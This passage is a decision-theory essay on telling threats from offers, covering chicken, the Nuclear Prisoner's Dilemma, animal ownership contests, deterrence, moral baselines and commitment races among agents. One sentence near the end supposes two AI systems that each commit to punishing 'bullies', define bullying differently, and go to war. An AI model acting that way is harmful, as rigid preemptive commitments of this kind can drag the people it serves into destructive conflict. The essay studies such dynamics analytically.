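| **P holds out** | 0, 0 | 89, 10 |
| **P gives way** | 10, 89 | 49.5, 49.5 |

These are the payoffs of a game of chicken with a mild crash. Each player does best by holding out while the other gives way, and worst if neither gives way. The payment of 90 corresponds to the top right cell, where P gains 89 and Q gains 10. The game is symmetric even though only P can do the harm.

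The same is true of the lamp, since either the shopkeeper or the customer can walk away from a sale that would benefit both. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the payoffs of bargaining over gains from trade, so it isn't surprising that such bargaining also resembles extortion. This resemblance makes a policy of accepting trades and refusing threats harder to apply, because almost any trade also contains a disagreement about price. Under the certain-failure test, both parties to that disagreement count as making threats, because a player who holds out against somebody certain to hold out gets 0 instead of 10.

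### Playing against a rock

In *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), the LessWrong user CronoDAS quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should never do worse than a rock, which does the same thing whatever anybody threatens, because the agent could easily do what the rock does. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. He says an agent gains by being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not by being able to respond to threats.

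One possible test treats an action as a threat if the player wouldn't have done the same to a rock, meaning something that behaves the same way whether or not it is threatened. Nobody would threaten a rock that never pays, or one that would hand over the money anyway. The extortionist makes a demand only because the target might respond to it.

In chicken, the answer depends on which rock the player faces. Against a rock that always Swerves, a player gets 5 by Daring and 0 by Swerving, so Daring is plain self-interest. Against a rock that always Dares, a player gets −100 by Daring and −1 by Swerving, so a player who Dares is either making a mistake or trying to impress somebody else. B can therefore say "I would have done the same to a rock", and A can deny it, because they have different rocks in mind.

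Replacing A with a rock that moves at random doesn't settle whether B's Dare was a threat, because B's best move depends on how often the rock Dares. If the rock Dares 3% of the time, B should Dare, since Daring is worth 1.85 and Swerving −0.03. At 10%, B should Swerve, since Daring is worth −5.5 and Swerving −0.1. The best move changes at about 4.8%, the same threshold at which a player should stop Daring against any opponent. Whether B's Dare counts as a threat therefore depends on how likely B should have thought A was to Dare.

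A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* raised a general version of this difficulty. Somebody had proposed defining the default as what the other player would do if they didn't think you could respond to incentives. The commenter replied that an agent who cannot respond to incentives is not well defined, because it must still act in some way and could act in many, such as giving away $1,000 by default.

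In chicken, the two players also cannot both meet Yudkowsky's standard of doing at least as well as a rock. A rock that always Dares gets 5 from an opponent who knows it is a rock and makes the best reply, so the players would each need at least 5, or at least 10 in total. Their payoffs add up to only 0 if both Swerve, 4 if only one Dares and −200 if they crash.

### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

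Yudkowsky's own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either uses it. Suppose the other payoffs are 2 each if both Cooperate and 1 each if both Defect. If one Cooperates and the other Defects, the Defector gets 3 and the Cooperator gets 0. Yudkowsky lets the players read each other's source code, as in the work of Barasz and colleagues, or gives them track records of doing what they say.

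Armstrong told an earlier version of the story in *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, with credit to Yudkowsky. A Baron chooses a rule that assigns a reply to each of a Countess's three possible moves. Under the rule called "nuclear blackmail", he Defects if she Cooperates and Nukes if she does anything else. If she takes the rule as given, she Cooperates to get 0 instead of −100, and the Baron gets 3.

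To see what refusal achieves here, consider three rules that either player could follow:

- A *blackmailer* Defects if the other player Cooperates, and otherwise Nukes.
- A *yielder* Cooperates with a blackmailer, and otherwise Defects.
- A *rock* always Defects.

The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's number first:

| | Blackmailer | Yielder | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmailer** | −100, −100 | 3, 0 | −100, −100 |
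| **Yielder** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Rock** | −100, −100 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the rock, this is chicken. Each player would most like to be a blackmailer facing a yielder, and two blackmailers destroy each other. The rock lets a player refuse threats without making any, which the drivers in chicken can't do. A player who plays the rock refuses a blackmailer's demand but takes nothing from a yielder, who gets 1 against the rock and 0 against a blackmailer.

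Someone who knows they are facing a rock has no reason to blackmail it, since they would get −100 instead of 1. Yudkowsky concludes that it is better to be a rock than to be able to give in to nuclear threats. He also wants the agent to improve on the rock by moving from mutual Defection to mutual Cooperation when both players can verify the deal, which raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2.

A rock does badly if it fails to deter blackmail. Suppose a yielder meets a blackmailer with probability *y* and a rock meets one with probability *r*, while everybody else Defects. The yielder averages 1 − *y* and the rock averages 1 − 101*r*. The rock does better only if its reputation makes blackmail more than 101 times rarer.

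### A player who nukes rocks

After quoting Yudkowsky's argument, CronoDAS imagines a threatener who has a good reason to nuke the rock. The threatener wants others to know that agents who turn themselves into rocks get nuked anyway, so that other victims keep believing surrender is their best option. The threatener considers this worth an occasional wasted nuke. CronoDAS says this turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Hawk/Dove, another name for chicken, with the threatener as a rock that always plays Hawk. The target can play Dove by Cooperating, or play Hawk by doing anything else, which gets them both nuked.

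The reply removes the difference between the rock and the blackmailer in the table above. Against a player who will certainly Nuke, a target gets −100 whether she quietly Defects or issues a nuclear threat of her own. It makes no difference here that the rock doesn't harm players who yield. The target can refuse peacefully only if the other player can still back off.

This case also brings two seemingly compatible pieces of advice into conflict. A rock that Defects gets −100 against this threatener, while a target who surrenders gets 0. The advice to do at least as well as a rock therefore allows the target to give in, but the advice never to respond to threats forbids it. Yudkowsky's exception for opponents who punish particular ways of deciding doesn't seem to apply, because this threatener punishes everyone who fails to Cooperate, however they decide.

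A defender of refusal could say that nobody would become such a threatener if targets refused. CronoDAS responds with another case, in which the threatener expects almost everybody it meets to give in and thinks nuclear war with the occasional rock is worth the risk. It became a threatener because of how other people behave, without considering any particular refuser, so a rock that meets it still gets nuked. With the payoffs above, if a fraction *r* of its targets refuse, the threatener averages 3 − 103*r*, compared with 1 if it threatens nobody. It does better by threatening as long as fewer than about 1.9% of its targets refuse.

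This seems to me the most serious objection to the rock argument, though it works only while refusers are rare. If one target in forty refuses, the threatener averages a payoff of about 0.4 and would do better to stop threatening.

### Threats in front of an audience

In his post on brinkmanship, Armstrong explains how an extortionist can gain by punishing a target who refuses. Armstrong imagines an extortionist with twenty targets, such as a mafia selling "protection". If one target resists and the mafia burns down his shop, the other nineteen learn that the threat is real. The extortionist might even hope for one resister, since a single punishment makes everyone else comply fully.

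In the extortion game, the extortionist loses 5 by punishing the resister and collects 10 from each of the other nineteen targets, for a net gain of 185. If he had let the resister off and the others had then refused as well, he would have gained nothing. When there is only one target, he gains nothing by carrying out a threat against someone with a settled policy of refusing.

The certain-failure test can therefore give the wrong answer when there is an audience. Under the test, an act is not extortion if it would be worth doing even against someone certain to refuse, and with nineteen onlookers the mafia's arson meets that condition. A commenter beneath Armstrong's post asks the same question but draws the opposite conclusion, counting threats as extortion exactly when they would be worth making and carrying out against someone certain to refuse, because they warn the others.

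Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, by which he means threatening to blow up a deal unless the other side improves it. A reputation for extortion helps the extortionist because his victims can't avoid him, but a reputation for blowing up deals is mostly a handicap because other people will offer fewer and worse deals.

The distinction depends on whether people can take their business elsewhere, as an example in one of the comments shows. Suppose no supplier will sell Walmart a product for less than $10, and finding a supplier costs Walmart $1. Walmart turns down an offer of $10.50 and publicises the refusal. It will now pay at least $11 in total to replace the supplier, so it has given up at least 50 cents to look tough. If the suppliers have nobody else to sell to, this resembles extortion, even though Walmart is only declining to buy.

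The number of players on each side also matters. When many potential hijackers are watching one government, the government has a stronger reason than they do to build a reputation, and they have less reason to carry out threats that fail. When there are many threateners and many targets, both sides have reputations to protect. Armstrong finds this case hard to predict and compares it to chicken. When there is only one player on each side, as in the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, he thinks extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same, because there is no clear default and neither side can leave.

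Building a reputation also takes a larger loss in chicken than in the mafia's case. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that extortion works well only if, among other things, the threatener can gain a lot compared with what he can lose, and the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts him. A crash in chicken hurts both players equally. A driver who crashes once to look tough loses 100. She then gets 5 instead of 0 from each later opponent who Swerves for her when both would otherwise have Swerved, so she needs twenty such opponents to make up the loss. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, a threatener loses 101 by nuking a rock instead of leaving it alone and gains 2 from each victim who surrenders, so he needs at least 51 of them.

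### Stones and boulders

A refuser can answer CronoDAS by treating a rock with a threat written on it like any other threatener. If people learn that the refuser yields to rocks, more of them will send rocks or make themselves as unresponsive as rocks, even if nothing the refuser does could change how this rock behaves. On this view the refuser should hold firm, or yield only with a probability low enough that the threatener doesn't gain by making the threat.

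The obvious objection is that you would swerve for a boulder rolling downhill towards your car, or for a charging animal too stupid to know or care what your policy is. But if you swerve for things that can't reason about you, other drivers have a motive to seem unable to reason about you too.

The usual reply is to ask why the boulder is there. If your policy doesn't affect how many boulders come down the hill, you should swerve, and swerving is hardly "giving in". If somebody made themselves as unresponsive as a boulder because they expected people to swerve, that is a threat and you should hold firm. The same goes for a company that sends a customer service agent with no authority to give refunds. The agent can't respond to your arguments, but the company chose to send someone who couldn't, so you are really dealing with the company.

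Real institutions fall somewhere between a landslide and a scheming driver. A comment on *Blackmail, continued* compares American prosecutors to a short computer program that threatens the defendant with many charges, settles for a reasonable conviction if he pleads guilty, and punishes him as harshly as possible if he doesn't. A defendant can't influence the program by signalling that he never gives in. A second comment replies that prosecutors follow the program because it works, or because their bosses reward them for following it, so it is "not an unincentivisable rock". Both comments could be right. If most defendants refused to plead guilty, prosecutors might eventually change their methods, but that would not help the defendant who is in court today.

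Some opponents would Dare whatever a driver's policy was, while strategic opponents Dare only if they expect her to Swerve. A driver who can't tell them apart has to consider how common each kind is. Suppose that, of every 1,000 opponents, one would Dare regardless, 50 are strategic, and the rest always Swerve. If she always Swerves, she loses 1 to each of the 51 who Dare. If she Dares against anyone who Dares, the 50 foresee this and Swerve, but she loses 100 in a crash with the one who can't be deterred, so Swerving is better. With 200 strategic opponents instead of 50, she would lose 201 by Swerving and still lose 100 by refusing. Refusing is better only if strategic opponents outnumber those who would Dare regardless by more than 99 to 1.

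But suppose each driver knows everything about how the other came to be the way it is. A has a fixed policy of never swerving for a Darer, which it adopted because it expected other drivers to swerve. That makes A the kind of boulder that B should refuse to swerve for. B adopted the same policy for the same reason, so A should refuse to swerve for B too. Each can protest that it became a boulder only to deter drivers like the other.

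## Possession and the status quo as the baseline

Neither payoffs nor motives distinguish two drivers who became unyielding for the same reason. But the parties to a real standoff usually differ in some other way, and often one already holds what both want. In the 1970s biologists worked out how such a difference can settle a contest even if it gives neither side an advantage in a fight.

### Hold firm if you were there first

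Biologists know chicken as the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over something worth *V* to whichever gets it, such as a patch of ground, and an injury costs *D*. Each can escalate, which means fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or display, which means putting on a show and retreating if the other escalates. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, gave the payoffs as follows:

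- If both escalate, each is equally likely to win or be injured, and expects (*V* − *D*)/2.
- If only one escalates, it gets *V* and the other gets 0.
- If both display, each has an even chance of winning, and expects *V*/2.

When the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize, the contest is a game of chicken, with escalating as Dare and displaying as Swerve. Maynard Smith and Parker looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population follows it, no rare mutant with a different strategy does better. If nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*, the counterpart of Daring 4.8% of the time.

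Now suppose that one animal was there first, and that both know it. They can then follow a rule that depends on their roles: hold firm if owner, yield if intruder. This rule is stable because it leads to one of chicken's two pure equilibria, so neither player gains by breaking it. With the standard payoffs, and if each animal is the owner half the time, a few possible strategies do this well in a population that follows the rule:

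| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Always Swerve | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always Dare | 5 | −100 | −47.5 |
| Swerve as owner, Dare as intruder | 0 | −100 | −50 |

The followers average 2, exactly what two copies get by tossing a shared coin, because ownership is doing the job of the coin.

The argument does not depend on what "owner" means. If everybody Swerves as owner and Dares as intruder, they reach the other pure equilibrium and again average 2, so the reverse rule is stable too. Where both rules are present, a player with either rule averages 2 against players who follow the same rule and −50 against players who follow the other, so the better rule is the one that more than half the population follows.

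Either rule would avoid the symmetry argument, because swapping A and B changes the situation if A is the owner. Either would also settle what a refusal policy requires. Under the ownership rule, the owner Dares and the intruder Swerves by default, so only an intruder who Dares is a threatener. A refuser can therefore Dare as owner and Swerve as intruder without ever giving in to a threat. In a population with the reverse rule, the same refuser would have to Swerve as owner and Dare as intruder.

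Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between two animals is completely unconnected with how well they fight or how much they want the prize. They analysed the case with no connection to show that a difference can settle a contest without one. A connection need not rule out the reverse rule, which they called "paradoxical". Suppose an owner gains 8 by Daring alone and an intruder gains only 5. An owner who expects the intruder to Dare still gets −1 by Swerving and −100 by Daring, so the paradoxical rule remains stable, but it is unlikely to get started. In a population that ignores ownership, owners and intruders are equally likely to meet a Darer, so the larger prize makes Daring worthwhile for owners when it isn't for intruders. Maynard Smith and Parker proved a similar result for contests of endurance, where the winner is whoever waits longer.

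Another reason to expect owners to win is that if intruders always won, each new owner would lose the territory to the next arrival, and nobody would keep it. Residents do reportedly give way to intruders in one social spider, *Oecobius civitas*. But this reason applies only if there is a next arrival, so it doesn't give two drivers who meet once a reason to favour either rule.

For either rule to be stable, fights must also be damaging enough, as Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. In chicken, an intruder who lost less than 1 in a crash would Dare against an owner. But when all the animals in a population respect ownership, they normally don't fight, so they rarely find out how damaging a fight would be.

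### Two owners of one sunspot

The best-known test of the ownership rule used speckled wood butterflies. N. B. Davies studied them in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976, marking several hundred, and published his results in 1978. Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females, while others patrolled the canopy. If a male flew down into an occupied sunspot, the two made a brief spiral flight and the visitor left. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018) is an interview with Davies about the study.

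Davies first checked that the visitors wanted the sunspots. He caught the owners and kept them in a net, and in every case a male from the canopy moved in and began to defend the sunspot. Once the newcomer had settled, Davies released the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even after only a minute or two of possession. Davies had expected the original owner to win easily, since it might have held the sunspot for hours. To check whether captivity had weakened the original owners, he also released some onto empty territories, and they quickly took them back.

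In the last set of trials, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing, so that both would have grounds to act as owner. The owner usually spotted the second male and chased him off, and Davies recalled succeeding only five times. When the two males eventually met, they had what he called an extraordinarily escalated fight.

These fights resemble what happens when two refusers meet in chicken. If the males were following the ownership rule, each applied it correctly to what he knew, and it required him to hold firm. But Davies didn't record which male returned to the sunspot, so the trials don't show whether strength or anything else decided the outcome.

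Other animals have behaved similarly. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment by Gilbert on a Californian swallowtail butterfly whose males occupy hilltops and wait there for females. Gilbert let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest before one withdrew. In *Territorial defence in the great tit*, Krebs removed pairs of birds and brought them back after replacements had moved in. The resulting contests were also longer and more violent than usual, and the longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to win. Possession was thus a matter of degree for the great tits, whereas Davies's butterflies seemed to treat it as all or nothing.

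An experiment by Kummer on hamadryas baboons, also reported by Maynard Smith and Parker, comes closer to separating the effects of possession and strength. Kummer gave a male fifteen minutes to bond with a female he had never met, while a second male watched. The second male avoided a fight when Kummer let him in. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the male who arrived first kept her. A fixed difference in strength can't explain both results, though the first arrival may have valued the female slightly more because he had already put effort into winning her.

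The butterfly result has not held up well. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots in encounters that at first averaged 50 seconds or more, whereas Davies had seen contests end within a few seconds. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, cite field observations that an owner who left for a while typically recaptured his sunspot from the newcomer after an aerial contest. They think territory owners generally win because they are better fighters or have more reason to persist.

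In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) experimented on two populations of the speckled wood butterfly and concluded that ownership is not an arbitrary cue in this species. They also ruled out the idea that males win because the sunspot has warmed them. They think naturally aggressive males end up as owners, and each win makes them more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* gives this some support. It found that among males that had never contested a territory before, the more active ones were more likely to win, while age and body shape made little difference.

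A more radical objection is that the butterflies may not know they are in a contest. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argues that males can't fully tell the sexes apart in flight and have no means of injuring a rival. Each chases the other in the hope that it is a receptive female, and the one that gives up first leaves. If so, a long chase between two males that both behave as owners is mistaken courtship rather than a clash of rival claims.

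Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept ownership as an arbitrary cue. He now thinks intruders left because sunspots were plentiful and another would soon come free, so none was worth a big fight.

This doesn't affect the mathematics, which requires only that both players see who the owner is and expect each other to act on it. But it weakens the case that animals often use ownership to settle contests when nothing else separates them. If owners win because they are more aggressive or have more to lose, ownership is mostly a sign of differences that are absent from symmetric chicken. Humans can use arbitrary rules more easily because they can agree on one and write it down.

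### Deterrence and compellence

Political writers often use possession to decide who is threatening whom. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is meant to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which is meant to make him act. A state that deters can set up its trip wire and wait, because the opponent has to make the first move. A state that compels usually has to move first, for example by starting a blockade, and keep going until the opponent complies. It also needs to set a deadline, since otherwise the opponent can keep promising to comply tomorrow.

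The distinction between deterrence and compellence fits the common intuition that a bank's defences differ from a robber's threats, but it requires an agreed status quo. When two cars are heading towards each other, "turn aside" sounds like compellence and "keep out of my lane" sounds like deterrence, though both demand that the other driver Swerve. Unless the drivers agree whose lane it is, each can describe her own demand as deterrence.

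Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019) retells an exchange from Schelling about Berlin. Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city wasn't worth a war to the United States. The visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". His argument concerned only who would have to move next. Soviet forces already held East Germany, so a Western attempt to change that would be the act that risked war, whatever anyone thought about how they had got there.

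A frontier can work this way even when one side considers it unjust. Baliga and Sjöström note that the Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe in violation of the Yalta agreement, which had promised free elections. The West conceded Eastern Europe, the Soviets conceded Western Europe, and the two sides avoided a direct confrontation there.

Their own model of territorial conflict explicitly depends on a status quo. Two players, A and B, start with fixed shares that together make up the whole territory. Each can leave things as they are or challenge the other by claiming more than its starting share. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. Without the starting shares, nothing in the model would determine who had challenged whom.

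The starting shares identify which player is the challenger, but they don't give the other player a reason to resist. In the model, the winner of a war takes the whole territory. Suppose that the whole territory is worth 1 to B and no territory is worth 0. B would win a war with probability 0.5 if neither player had moved first, but A moves first, which lowers B's chance by 0.1. War would also reduce B's payoff by 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B, so B does better to concede any claim that leaves it land worth more than 0.2. This is true whether B began with half the territory or nine tenths of it. A refusal policy would make B's original share matter by committing B to fight for it, provided that A knows this before making its claim.

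An owner that values its land more does not necessarily resist more. In the hawk-dove game, a more valuable prize gives an owner a stronger motive to Dare. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that builds settlements on its territory may become more willing to give up some of that territory, because it could lose everything it has built in a war. This willingness encourages the other side to challenge. The results differ because the hawk-dove prize is indivisible, whereas a state can surrender part of its land to save the rest.

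### A frontier that nobody had drawn

China and India had no agreed starting shares along much of their border. Baliga and Sjöström write that in 1958 and 1959 both countries began pushing forces into remote, previously mostly unoccupied mountain regions. The historian John Garver, whom they cite, traced these moves partly to domestic politics. Mao was struggling with the results of agricultural collectivisation, and Nehru faced intense criticism for having befriended China while it repressed Tibet. Under Nehru's "forward policy", India set up military outposts in the disputed areas. According to Baliga and Sjöström, neither government wanted a war, but neither could back down once committed. The two countries fought in October and November 1962.

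The two governments had never jointly defined the border or who had jurisdiction on either side of it. An outpost that one government thought was on its own land could therefore look like an invasion to the other. In Schelling's terms, each could say that it was deterring an intruder and that the other was trying to compel a retreat.

A hypothetical example shows how this defeats a rule of respecting possession. Suppose each state believes that it is entitled to 60% of a territory and already holds it. Each sends soldiers to the edge of its own 60% and intends to go no further. Together they have claimed 120%, so their forces meet in an overlapping fifth of the land. Baliga and Sjöström's model can't represent this case, because its shares must add up to 100%. If an outsider assigned each state half, the model would count both as challengers, but each state would see only the other as one.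 The two states go to war even though each follows the seemingly peaceful policy of fighting for what it believes it already holds and never attacking what it believes the other holds.

This resembles Davies's last set of trials, except that each butterfly had actually occupied the sunspot without knowing about the other, whereas the two governments knew about each other's claims. More information about troop positions would not have been enough to establish where the border was.

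### What people owe each other

When nobody agrees about possession, morality might supply a baseline instead. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers, roughly, by comparing them with the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and the two may differ. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested using whichever course of events the recipient would prefer as the baseline. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

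A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* tests both baselines with the case of a child drowning in a pond. A passer-by says he will pull the child out only if you pay him $1,000. If the default is that strangers do nothing, he is selling a service. Most people would call it blackmail, and someone replying in the same thread explains that this is because the default is saving the child, which somebody should do. They apply the same reasoning to marriage, saying that a wife who demands money for staying faithful is extorting it, since she is supposed to be faithful anyway, but that if she would otherwise divorce her husband, she may let him pay her to stay.

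A moral baseline works better here than a prediction of what the passer-by would have done if you couldn't respond to incentives. Another commenter points out that a decent person would then have saved the child for nothing, so his demand is blackmail. An imaginary agent that cares only about paperclips would have let the child drown, so the same demand from it is trade. The predictive test is therefore more likely to count a demand as trade the less the rescuer cares about children. A moral baseline avoids this because the duty to rescue applies to both.

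The duty settles who is threatening whom because it falls on one person and hardly anybody disputes it. In the firefighters' strike, both sides have duties. Suppose the union Dares by staying on strike and the city Dares by refusing a pay rise. The union is the threatener if firefighters owe the public protection at their present pay, and the city is the threatener if it owes them better pay. Many people would accept both duties, which makes both sides threateners, because each breaches its duty by holding firm.

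Custom may not settle the baseline, even though the city and the union have signed contracts before. If prices have risen by a tenth since the last contract, "the same pay as before" could mean the same number of dollars or the same purchasing power. The city will prefer the first reading and the union the second.

Nozick's suggestion to use whichever baseline the recipient of the possible threat prefers makes this kind of disagreement worse in chicken. Suppose A goes first by custom, but morally B should. A prefers the customary baseline, so B's Dare counts as a threat against A. B prefers the moral baseline, so A's Dare also counts as a threat against B. The suggestion protects a slave from his owner's version of normality, but when each party is both threatener and recipient, it gives each the baseline that favors it.

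### When both claim to have been first

A status quo settles the roles if both players can see it, interpret it the same way and expect each other to respect it. They don't have to think it fair, as the division of Europe shows, but a sense of injustice can make it harder to maintain. Baliga and Sjöström allow for players who get some satisfaction from correcting an unjust status quo. That satisfaction offsets some of the downside of a challenge or even makes it attractive in itself, so such a player may challenge the status quo despite knowing exactly who holds what.

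The players also need to agree about the facts nearly all the time. Suppose that both follow the ownership rule and that the real owner always knows who he is, but the intruder wrongly believes himself to be the owner with probability *s*. They then crash with probability *s*, and otherwise average 2 each, so the expected payoff is

2(1 − *s*) − 100*s* = 2 − 102*s*

This falls below 0 once *s* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Above that, both players would do better if everybody always Swerved. The rule stops being an equilibrium at about 2.5%, because a player who believes he is the owner then has a 4.8% chance of facing somebody who believes the same, which is high enough that he should Swerve. Maynard Smith and Parker likewise found that escalated fights become more common when animals can't read the cue reliably. People in a long dispute over land or wages surely misjudge in their own favour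 more often than one time in fifty.

Even an agreed rule gives people something new to compete for. Under the ownership rule, the owner gets 5 and the intruder gets −1, so being the owner when they meet is worth up to 6. Two drivers who both know this will race to the junction, and two states will hurry to build outposts. If they arrive together, they are back in chicken with more at stake, because each has put effort or resources into getting there.

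A refuser must also decide whether to respect possessions taken by force. If it does, others can profit by seizing things quickly and then calling any attempt to recover them a threat. If it doesn't, it has to decide how far back to look for seizures. In an extension of Baliga and Sjöström's model, the outcome of today's conflict becomes tomorrow's status quo, and a player who has lost land may try to take it back. The two players can then disagree about whether this restores the old border or attacks the present one. To settle which of them is the threatener, they would first have to agree on which date's border counts, and each would choose a date when it held the land.

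## Two agents with different prior beliefs

A player who cannot show that it was there first may still object that the other player left it worse off than it had expected. Using the player's prior expectations as the baseline requires no border, contract or custom, because every player has some expectations before the game begins. This baseline also suits an updateless agent, which already judges its policies by its prior.

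With the standard payoffs, an agent Dares if its prior gives the other less than a 4.8% chance of Daring. Suppose A and B each put that chance at 2%. Each expects −100 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.98 = 2.9 from Daring and −0.02 from Swerving, so both Dare and they crash. Each can complain that it had expected 2.9. But their expectations add up to 5.8, and the two players' payoffs in chicken never total more than 4, so at least one was bound to be disappointed.

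Other priors lead to other outcomes:

| A's estimate that B Dares | B's estimate that A Dares | What happens | Payoffs expected (A, B) | Payoffs received (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Crash | 2.9, 2.9 | −100, −100 |
| 2% | 10% | A Dares, B Swerves | 2.9, −0.1 | 5, −1 |
| 10% | 2% | A Swerves, B Dares | −0.1, 2.9 | −1, 5 |
| 10% | 10% | Both Swerve | −0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

In every row, a player who faces a Dare does worse than it expected, and this holds for almost any prior. Such a player gets −1 at best. If it thought the other would Dare with probability *p*, it could expect at least −*p* by Swerving, which is better than −1 unless it was certain of the Dare. So if we compare outcomes with expected payoffs, nearly every Dare is a threat, and in a crash both players are threateners. Using "both Swerve" as the default leads to the same conclusion with less arithmetic.

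The exception helps bullies. If A has made B give way so often that B is certain A will Dare, B expects −1 and gets −1, so A's Daring does not count as a threat. If B then Dares, A does much worse than it expected, so B counts as the threatener. Nozick's slave owner could use the same baseline to describe a day without a beating as a gift.

"What I expected" could also mean the other player's most likely move. Then B's Dare is a threat if A thought B would probably Swerve. Both agents in the first row are again threateners, and a frequent victim now loses its protection once it thinks a Dare is more likely than not. On either reading, B cannot check what A expected, and A gains by claiming to have been optimistic.

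### Racing to commit

A player can change what the other expects by committing. If B sees A throw out its steering wheel, B's probability that A will Dare rises from 2% to 100%, and B Swerves. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when both players know this. He worries about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

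Each agent also wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. If B knows that A will look at B's car before deciding, B throws out its steering wheel, and once A sees this, A's best move is to Swerve. If A has committed without looking, B gains nothing by throwing out its wheel, because A will not respond. A is therefore better off if B knows that A never looked, provided B hasn't reasoned in the same way about A.

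According to Kokotajlo, each agent learns about the other along its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Committing "first" therefore depends on what the other agent has learned, not on the clock. Suppose B throws out its steering wheel on Monday, and A does the same on Tuesday before learning what B did. They crash, and B gained nothing by committing a day earlier. Now suppose that on Monday A works out from B's source code that B will commit on Friday. A treats the Friday commitment as a fact and prepares to Swerve, so B wins the race before it has committed.

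Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may still fail to foresee the crash and commit to something better, because the wish to influence others pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or taking the larger share and ending the game. Together they do best by passing for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Likewise, agents would all gain by learning more before anyone commits, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

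He describes his claims as weakly held and does not predict that disastrous commitments will usually result. It seems hard to dispute that the agents he describes would race, though few real agents are such pure bullies and cowards.

In chicken, an agent that wants to protect itself and one that wants to exploit others both commit to Dare, and they have equal reason to commit early. If A wins the race to commit, we can infer that B learned of A's commitment in time, but not which of them was the aggressor. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies, define bullying differently, and end up at war.

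### Letting a move depend on what one learns

Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, thinks commitment races come from a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can use that information, but it also gives anyone who controls or predicts the information influence over what it does.

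He introduces the trade-off with a bet. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor gives you $1,000 if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of (1,000 − 100)/2 = $450, but now paying just costs you $100. An updateless agent still pays, because the policy was good by its prior. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* adds a second visit, a week later, in which the predictor asks again about the same toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the same calculation favours paying again.

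Soto then replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that expects to face the bet would rather not let its choice depend on the digit. But the digit might be useful for something else, and the agent can't foresee every use.

In chicken, the information that matters is the other player's move. Suppose a fraction *f* of opponents Dare whatever A does, while the rest make the best reply to A's policy. A could adopt one of two policies:

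- **Respond to B's move.** A Swerves if B Dares and Dares if B Swerves. A never crashes, but the opponents who adapt will now Dare as well, so A gets −1 every time.
- **Dare regardless.** The opponents who adapt will Swerve, and A crashes into the others. A averages −100*f* + 5(1 − *f*) = 5 − 105*f*.

Daring regardless of B's move is better if *f* is below 6/105, about 5.7%. This is slightly higher than the usual 4.8% because a responsive A tempts its opponents to Dare. Whether A should respond to B's move therefore depends on A's estimate of *f*, which has to come from its prior because observing B first would defeat the purpose of committing in advance.

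A can't avoid the trade-off by choosing at the last moment not to observe B, because even thinking about what B might do is a rough simulation of B and could already influence A. Learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't avoid it either. B can influence that decision if it depends on what A has learned, and if it doesn't, A could just as well have made it beforehand.

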